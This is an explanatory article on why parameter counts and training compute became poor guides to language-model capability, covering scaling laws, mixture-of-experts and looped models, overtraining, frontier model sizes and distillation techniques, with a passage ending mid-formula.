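# Why parameter count and training compute became unreliable measures of what a language model can do

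## What the two numbers measure and why they once ranked models

A large language model is a computer program that a developer trains to predict text and then adapts to answer questions, write code or carry out other tasks. Its parameter count is the number of adjustable values inside it, and its training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to adjust them. Both numbers were easy to compare and long served as a rough guide to a model's capability. Around 2020 to 2022, the model with the larger numbers was usually the better one. The numbers have since become unreliable guides, largely because developers learned to train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation) and to let a model work longer on each answer (test-time compute).

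### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network invented in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer mostly multiplies lists of numbers by big tables of other numbers. The entries in those tables are the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The main dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

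Training starts with pretraining, in which the model goes through a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text it has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, about 1.95. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody's writing is fully predictable.

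Pretraining produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it consists of more training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, pretraining creates latent abilities in the model, and post-training draws them out. Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The older literature frequently cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects on which random guessing scores 25%.

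That leaves training compute, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication. A simple argument gives the total for a training run. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and the result goes into a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. This is the forward pass, and it is also what a finished model does each time it writes a token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to lower the loss. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two: one carries the error back to the layer below, and the other gives the change to the layer's own parameters. That costs another 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and over D training tokens

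C ≈ 6ND.

The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text and not with the parameter count. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 2,048 tokens, this is about 2% of the total. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked the rule against a fuller count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The two counts agreed to within 10%, and most closely for the largest model.

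The parameter count N is slightly ambiguous. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues included them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used the standard formula to recompute the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper from the listed layer sizes. The results differed from the published figures for all 50 models, by as much as 15.2%.

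### The law that favoured size

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in parameter count, falling by about 5% with each doubling as long as data was plentiful. It also followed power laws in dataset size and compute. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for dataset size and 0.050 for compute.

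Two further findings made the parameter count look like a good summary of a model. First, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Second, when the researchers tested their models on kinds of text absent from training, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell along with the loss on the training text.

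According to the same paper, the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers more or less did this. Hoffmann and colleagues listed large models in early 2022, and of the five largest that used all their parameters on every token, four had trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

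The simplest reason the two numbers once agreed is that developers trained their models on similar amounts of data. If D is the same for every model, training compute (6ND) is N times a constant, so ranking models by size gives the same order as ranking them by compute.

### The law that favoured data

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens, using more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, the small ones on more tokens and the large ones on fewer. For each budget, final loss was lowest at an intermediate size. The way this best size changed with the budget implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to C^0.5, where C is compute. Both should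 therefore increase about 3.2 times when compute increases tenfold. This work led to the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

Another of the methods fitted a formula to all the runs at once:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly random. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text.

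Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier study's different result to its learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training steps shrink over a run. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a better explanation in the study's omission of embeddings from the parameter count. The embedding table makes up a large share of a very small model, so leaving it out changes the shape of the fitted curve. When they used the 2022 formula to simulate models in the 2020 size range and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the old 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Changing the schedule in their small tests barely affected the exponent.

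### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the new law on its own largest model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the same compute would have produced a better model with 40 to 70 billion parameters. So they trained one at the top of that range, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

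The table compares the two models with the other large models of the day. The parameter and token counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the last three columns are calculated from the 6ND rule and the published constants. The losses are the formula's predictions for a model of that size, trained on that amount of data DeepMind's way. Nobody measured them, and the real models used different texts and tokenizers.

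| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) | Loss by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.052 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.002 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.002 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.993 |
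| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 |

Excluding Chinchilla, in the last row, the models rank in the same order by size, compute and predicted loss. Chinchilla is the smallest model in the table but has the lowest predicted loss. MT-NLG, a joint project of Microsoft and Nvidia, has a higher predicted loss than Chinchilla despite having nearly eight times the parameters and almost 1.5 times the training compute.

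Gopher's size penalty is 0.052 and its data penalty is 0.251. One percent more parameters would have lowered its predicted loss by about 0.0002, while one percent more tokens would have lowered it by about 0.0007 for the same extra compute. Chinchilla has a larger size penalty, 0.083, but a smaller data penalty, 0.163. By the 6ND rule, it also used 17% more compute than Gopher. With training cut to 1.2 trillion tokens to make the compute equal, Chinchilla's predicted loss would still be lower, at 1.94 compared with Gopher's 1.99.

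The 2020 law ranks Gopher and Chinchilla in the wrong order. Its joint formula for size and data, using the constants from its separate laws for each, predicts a loss of about 1.71 for Gopher and 1.74 for Chinchilla, where lower is better. The absolute values mean little here because the law was fitted with a different dataset and tokenizer, but a developer who trusted its ranking would have had no reason to build Chinchilla.

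A gap of 0.05 means that the smaller model gives the right token about 6% more probability on average, and the difference was easy to see on benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that Chinchilla beat MT-NLG on all but one of the common-sense tests they ran.

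Part of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from differences other than the split between model size and data. Chinchilla's training used a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a side test at 680 million parameters, this setup clearly outperformed Gopher's. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which made it more likely that test material appeared in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this concern about the language-modelling tests and gave more weight to benchmarks such as MMLU, where they thought leakage was less likely.

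### The corrected fit

The published constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a figure from the 2022 paper. The formula with its published constants fitted those runs badly. Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data penalty by around 13% at a typical dataset size. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them and so stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. This mistake also explained the error bars, which were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

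The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The order is unchanged, but the gap is less than half as large as before. The old constants also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the paper's other two methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. With the new constants, adding one percent more parameters or one percent more tokens would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss by almost the same amount, about 0.0003, as expected at the best split. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the ratio stays near 20 whichever way one counts the parameters.

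The formula may be less reliable for models that are not so well balanced, because it adds a size penalty to a data penalty as if neither affected the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested that assumption on two large grids of training runs and found errors of several percent where size and data were most out of proportion. They removed most of the error by raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power. Gopher, with about one token per parameter, is toward one of those extremes, and the formula predicts a gap between it and Chinchilla of only 1 to 3% of the loss. An error of several percent could exceed that gap, so researchers had to train Chinchilla to find out which model was better.

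Long extrapolations are even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative constants that matched each of four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

### From size and compute to ability

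Both laws predict loss, but people use models to do tasks. To conclude that a model with more parameters and more training compute can do more, a reader has to make four further assumptions. All four were roughly true in 2021, though people seldom stated them.

1. **Developers build their models alike and split compute between size and data in a similar way.** When they do, one number stands in for the other, as in the first five rows of the table. Chinchilla was the first famous exception. What strained the premise for good was the spread of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and of overtraining, in which a developer goes far past 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. That ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget.

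2. **A lower loss brings better performance on tasks.** Chinchilla's benchmark results are good evidence for this, and OpenAI has reported the same pattern over a longer period, with fluent conversation arriving at one level of loss and useful step-by-step reasoning at a lower one. The link was never even across subjects. The Gopher paper found large gains from scale in reading comprehension and fact-checking and smaller ones in logic and mathematics, and formal logic and college mathematics were among the four MMLU subjects where Chinchilla did worse than Gopher. The premise came under strain as post-training grew: thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's published losses barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years of obvious progress.

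3. **Every model spends about the same small effort on an answer.** On MMLU a model of Gopher's generation picked one of four options directly. Writing a token costs about 2N FLOP, so the effort behind an answer depended on the model's size and on little else, and a comparison of sizes already took it into account. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, ended that, and since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented a system that chooses between a quick reply and longer thinking, even one product name can cover very different amounts of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that greater compute at answering time, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so their separate effects are hard to tell apart.

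4. **What a model learns is paid for in its own training run.** The D in the formula counts tokens and takes no account of where they came from. If people wrote all the text, 6ND is a fair record of the computation behind the model. Distillation strained this premise, because a student model's training data can come from a teacher whose own, much larger training bill appears nowhere in the student's 6ND. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early case, Orca, a model of 13 billion parameters that learned to imitate the reasoning of far larger ones.

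## Total, active and overtrained parameters

While developers built their models in similar ways, a single parameter count was a fair guide to a model's memory needs, arithmetic per token and training compute. For a model released in 2026, these three quantities depend on different counts, and "size" can mean any of those counts.

### Stored and active parameters

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. In the standard design, the feed-forward block holds about two thirds of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with a router and many smaller blocks, called experts. For each token, the router scores every expert and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs. The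 next token may go to different experts, and so may the same token in the next layer.

Inkling Small is a mixture-of-experts model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it has 42 layers and sends each token to 6 of 256 experts, plus 2 shared experts that process every token. The model stores 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion, or 4.3%, are active for a given token. This is higher than the 3.1% of experts that process each token (8 of 258) because every token also passes through attention.

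The memory a model needs depends on its total parameter count. Any token may use any of Inkling Small's experts, so the chips must hold all 276 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 552 gigabytes, and the developer recommends at least 600. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameter count. At two FLOP per active parameter, Inkling Small needs about 24 billion FLOP per token, the same as a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with 12 billion parameters. The rule for training compute becomes 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

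The table lists eight open-weights models and gives their scores on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The figures come from the same model card, except those for GLM-5.2. Its parameter counts are from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, and its score is from Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026).

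| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 51 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 41 |
| Inkling Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 38 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 230 billion | 10 billion | 38 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 310 billion | 15 billion | 37 |
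| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 34 |

Neither total nor active parameter count ranks the models in the order of their scores. Nemotron 3 Ultra has the most active parameters and ties with MiniMax M2.7, which has the fewest. GLM-5.2 scored ten points higher than Inkling, although the two do almost the same arithmetic per token and Inkling stores 231 billion more parameters. These models come from different companies with different data and post-training, so the table can't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that size explains little when everything else varies.

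The choice of count also affects how surprising a result looks. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2, and called the small model "truly astonishing". GLM-5.2 has about 28 times as many total parameters as the Qwen model. But the Qwen model is dense, so GLM-5.2 has only about 1.5 times as many active parameters.

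### Loops and low precision

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. Thinking Machines Lab released one with 24 layers, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. It runs the middle layers three times (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). That gives the model three sizes. It stores 26 billion parameters, uses 3.1 billion different ones per token, and does as much arithmetic as if it used 5.4 billion (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026).

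The last figure is the unrolled count, which Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, define as

N_unroll = N_active + (R − 1) × N_loop,

where R is the number of passes and N_loop the number of parameters in the repeated part. For Inkling 2 Mini, 5.4 = 3.1 + 2 × 1.15, so the loop contains about 1.15 billion active parameters. Compute depends on the unrolled count, both in training and in use.

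A second pass through the same parameters is worth less than a pass through new ones. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference with 116 training runs. Their models used one, two, four or eight passes, and the researchers shortened the repeated block as the passes increased, so that every model ran 20 layers per token. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with the parameter count replaced by

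N_once + r^φ × N_rec,

where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec those in the loop, and r the passes. If φ were 1, each pass would be as good as a fresh block; if it were 0, extra passes would add nothing. The fit gave 0.46. Four passes therefore make a block count for about 1.9 blocks while costing as much compute as four. A model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

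On this evidence looping wastes compute, but it can still make sense when memory is the limit. *Parcae* (2026) kept the parameter count fixed, at 140 or 370 million, and found that the best use of extra training compute was to increase the number of passes and the amount of data together. The benefit of more passes eventually levels off, though. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, fitted three formulas to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss at sixteen. A formula in which every pass adds the same amount had a typical error of 0.26, compared with 0.03 for a power law and 0.009 for a formula with a ceiling. The ceiling is higher for mixture-of-experts models, since the router can pick different experts on each pass. At equal training compute, a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion stored parameters matched a non-looped one with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests.

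Both counts also become less reliable guides to memory use when developers store parameters at lower precision. A parameter usually takes up 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding it to about 4 bits loses some information but leaves the parameter count unchanged. Nvidia's 4-bit format cuts Inkling Small's memory requirement from 600 gigabytes to 180, so the model fits on one B300 chip instead of four. Towards AI's *Open Models Find Their Role as Agent Token Bills Rise* gives a similar reduction for Nemotron 3 Ultra, from about 1.1 terabytes to 331 gigabytes. At the lower precision, Nemotron takes up less memory than Inkling Small does at 16 bits, despite having twice as many parameters.

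### Overtraining

Even among dense models, parameter count became a much less reliable measure of capability when developers began to overtrain, that is, to train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Overtraining pays off for a developer with many users because the savings on each token processed for them eventually exceed the extra cost of training.

The table compares Chinchilla with a hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. The losses come from the Chinchilla formula, first with the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues and then with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

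| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size penalty (published constants) | 0.083 | 0.175 |
| Data penalty (published constants) | 0.163 | 0.084 |
| Predicted loss (published constants) | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Predicted loss (corrected constants) | 1.97 | 2.02 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| FLOP per token in use | 140 billion | 16 billion |

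With the published constants, the small model nearly matches one almost nine times its size. It takes about 1.2 times as much compute to train and about a ninth as much to run, so the compute saved in running it offsets the extra training compute after roughly 1.1 trillion tokens.

With the corrected constants, the gap in loss grows to about 0.05. More data can't close it, because even with unlimited text the predicted loss of an 8-billion-parameter model would be 1.99, still above Chinchilla's. The small model's predicted loss does equal that of a 33-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, but reaching it took more than five times as much training compute. Parameter count therefore understates what the small model can do, while training compute overstates it.

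Neither version of the formula is very trustworthy this far from the balanced ratio. Videau and colleagues found errors of several percent for lopsided models, which is more than the difference between the two versions. The formula also treats every token as fresh and equally useful, so it doesn't account for repeated text or better filtering, and it leaves out post-training. Because loss is an average, two models with the same loss can be good at different things.

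For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear whether to measure training tokens per active parameter or per stored parameter. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained the larger Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, which is about 1,100 tokens per active parameter but 46 per stored parameter. Its pretraining compute was about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from the active parameter count. Using the total count by mistake would give a figure 24 times too high.

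### Frontier models after GPT-4

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) argued that these models had shrunk by about a factor of ten. Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. If the earlier trend had continued, the best models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. Erdil instead estimated about 200 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

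Part of the evidence came from open models. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outperformed the original GPT-4 on a composite of benchmarks. For closed models, Erdil estimated size from price and speed. To generate a token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory, so a larger model is slower unless more chips share the work, which costs more. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and generated at most about 55 tokens per second, while GPT-4o cost $10 and generated 100 to 150. Erdil modelled the price and speed of scaled-down versions of GPT-4 running on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. GPT-4o's price and speed matched those of a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

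Erdil thought this estimate could be off by a factor of two, which would still leave GPT-4o far smaller than GPT-4. The estimate's bigger weakness is its assumption that GPT-4o was built like GPT-4. A model that activates a smaller share of its parameters could store more of them and run just as fast.

After ChatGPT's release, serving users became so expensive that overtraining small models saved money, and developers also used distillation to improve these models. The move from the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's had already shifted compute from parameters to data. Reasoning gave developers another reason to keep models small, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees needs to generate text quickly. Developers could also spend compute on generating better training data, which raises the cost of training without making the model larger.

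Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. By 2026 the largest models had grown again. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, and TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese press article from August 2026, gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 and 3.5 trillion for the largest Qwen 3.8. Only estimates and rumours are available for the leading American models. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* estimates that frontier models in 2026 have about 10 trillion total parameters, based on chip memory, the number of chips that can work closely together, pretraining compute and scaling laws. TMTPost reported the same figure as a rumour about OpenAI's GPT-6 before the model's release. If this figure is right, frontier models are now more than five times as large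 as GPT-4 and about 50 times as large as Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o.

The LessWrong post also suggests that price can be a poor guide to a model's size. It attributes the high price and slow speed of Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 to a shortage of suitable Amazon chips. Its author guesses that the later and better Opus 4.8 started from the same pretrained model as Opus 4.0. If so, Opus improved without changing size.

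### Inkling and Inkling Small

Comparing models from one developer removes some of these complications. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling and Inkling Small two weeks apart and trained them with a similar recipe. Inkling has about 3.5 times as many total parameters and 3.4 times as many active ones, but it scored 41 on the index and Inkling Small scored 40. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling Small generated about 24,000 tokens per task and Inkling about 25,000, so longer reasoning doesn't explain why the smaller model scored nearly as high.

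The two models' total scores are close, but their scores on individual tests differ more. The next table shows each difference multiplied by the test's weight in the index, as published by Artificial Analysis (2026). A positive effect favours Inkling Small.

| Test | Weight | Inkling Small | Inkling | Effect on the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 16% | 55% | 55% | 0.0 |
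| τ³-Banking (customer-service agent) | 14% | 15.5% | 23.7% | −1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12% | 31.6% | 29.7% | +0.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 8% | 31% | 40% | −0.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 48.7% | 46.1% | +0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 6% | 89.5% | 87.2% | +0.1 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 6% | 8.3% | 5.4% | +0.2 |
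| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 4% | 43% | 37% | +0.2 |

Inkling Small gains about one point from science, programming and making fewer false claims, but loses nearly two points on the banking test and factual accuracy. Either model could have scored higher overall if the tests had been weighted differently.

Inkling Small's results are mixed on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools, although Artificial Analysis describes it as weaker on them. It trailed Inkling on the banking test but was slightly ahead on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that makes up 20% of the index. It also did better on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects outside the index, and needed 34 turns per task compared with Inkling's 81. Much of that lead came from better presentation, since the two models met almost the same share of the graders' requirements (20% and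 19%).

Inkling has a clearer advantage over Inkling Small in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the developer reports that Inkling scored 43.9% and Inkling Small scored 20.6%. According to Artificial Analysis, models with fewer total parameters typically have lower factual accuracy.

Four months later, the same developer's Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on a newer version of the index, which gives generally lower scores. Inkling Small has about ten times as many parameters in total as Inkling 2 Mini and does more than twice as much arithmetic per token, but Artificial Analysis lists it at 13 on the current index.

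## How distillation puts a large model's abilities into a small one

Overtraining can make a small model good, but it takes trillions of tokens. A developer who already has a large model can get there with less training through distillation, in which the small model (the student) learns from the large one (the teacher). Two students with the same parameter count and training compute can differ a good deal in ability, depending on the teacher and on how each student learns from it.

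### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to reproduce a teacher's probabilities and gave the method its name. The loss has two parts:

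L = (1 − λ) × (−log q_correct) + λ × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i),

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The first part is the ordinary loss on the correct token, at temperature 1. The second compares the student with the teacher, both at temperature T, and λ sets the balance between the two. The factor T² is there because a higher temperature weakens the second part's effect on the parameters by about 1/T².

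Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The last two rows of the table show how strongly one training step at temperature 1 pushes each of the student's logits up or down. This push equals the target probability minus the student's probability.

| | tea | coffee | water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
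| Teacher, temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Correct token only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Push from the correct token | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Push from the teacher | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The correct token gives the student no information about coffee and water except that neither came next. If the text had continued with "coffee", as it would about one time in five, the push would have been +0.70 for coffee and −0.50 for tea. If the teacher's probabilities are right, the pushes from real text average out to the teacher's +0.20 for tea, −0.10 for coffee and −0.10 for water, but only over many occurrences. In a hundred occurrences, "coffee" would come up 20 times, give or take 4, and "water" 10 times, give or take 3. Most sentences occur only once, but the teacher supplies the average straight away, so a student can learn from less text.

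A student that matched the teacher perfectly would have a loss of 0.80 here, because the teacher's predictions are uncertain. The student in the table has a loss of 0.89. The difference, 0.085, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, the part of the loss that training can remove.

Hinton and colleagues needed to raise the temperature because their classifiers nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 1. A network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. A small network could learn from these probabilities which 2s look like 3s, but at temperature 1 they barely affect the loss. At temperature 20, a small network that learned from a large one made 74 test errors on handwritten digits, compared with 146 for a small network trained normally and 67 for the large one.

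Text is different, because many continuations are reasonable and the probabilities are already spread out. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on language models and got the best students at 1.

Storing the teacher's full probabilities over a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens takes about 129 kilobytes for every token of text, and Busbridge and colleagues estimated that their whole dataset would need about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the probabilities of the most likely tokens saves space, but it made their student models worse unless training also used the actual next token in the text.

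### Learning from text the teacher wrote

A developer can instead have the teacher write text and train the student on it with the ordinary next-token loss. In the example, the student would see "tea" seven times in ten but never the teacher's probabilities. This discards much of the information, but it works with any teacher whose output the developer can read. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) points out that proprietary models often don't reveal their probabilities, and that different model families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up.

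For reasoning models, the text is a chain of thought. The teacher receives questions with known answers and writes out its steps and a final answer for each. The developer discards every example with a wrong answer. The student then learns to minimise

−Σ log P_S(reasoning, answer | question),

where P_S is the probability the student gives to the teacher's whole output and the sum runs over the remaining examples. What the student gets out of this is mostly content. Published solutions tend to leave out the checks and false starts that a reasoning model writes down.

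### Scoring the student's own text

A student that trains only on a teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In use, each token follows the student's own earlier tokens, and one bad step can lead into text unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation limits these compounding errors, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, by training the student on text it has written itself:

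1. The student writes an answer to a question.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A training step makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

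In the example, "tea" scores ln(0.7/0.5), or +0.34. "Coffee" scores −0.41 and "water" −0.69. Weighted by how often the student would write each word, the average is −0.092. With the sign reversed, this is the reverse KL divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i).

Reverse divergence swaps the roles of teacher and student. A student that always wrote "tea" would have a reverse divergence of 0.36 but an infinite forward divergence, because it gives no probability to other words that the teacher might produce. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes the reverse version as penalising a student for putting probability where the teacher puts little, but not for dropping alternatives that the teacher covers. The reverse version therefore suits a student too small to copy everything. For pretraining on fixed text, though, Busbridge and colleagues found the forward version consistently better.

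Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer gives one signal for thousands of tokens. On-policy distillation gives one for each token, which is why it needs fewer samples, according to *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The signal is more or less detailed depending on whether developers compare the teacher and student over the whole vocabulary, over the student's most likely tokens, or only on the token the student wrote, three options described in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026). The last option is noisier but right on average, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the most common in earlier work.

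### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured how much a teacher model helps a student in pretraining. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on text the teacher had not seen in training. In one set of runs, six teachers, each trained at 20 tokens per parameter, taught students of many sizes at four compute budgets. In another, they held four students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training data. A third set paired ten teachers with students of five sizes.

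Teachers with the same loss produced students with the same loss, whether they had reached it through size or through data. One number, L_T, is therefore enough to describe the teacher. For a student with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the formula fitted to 697 runs is

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ, with

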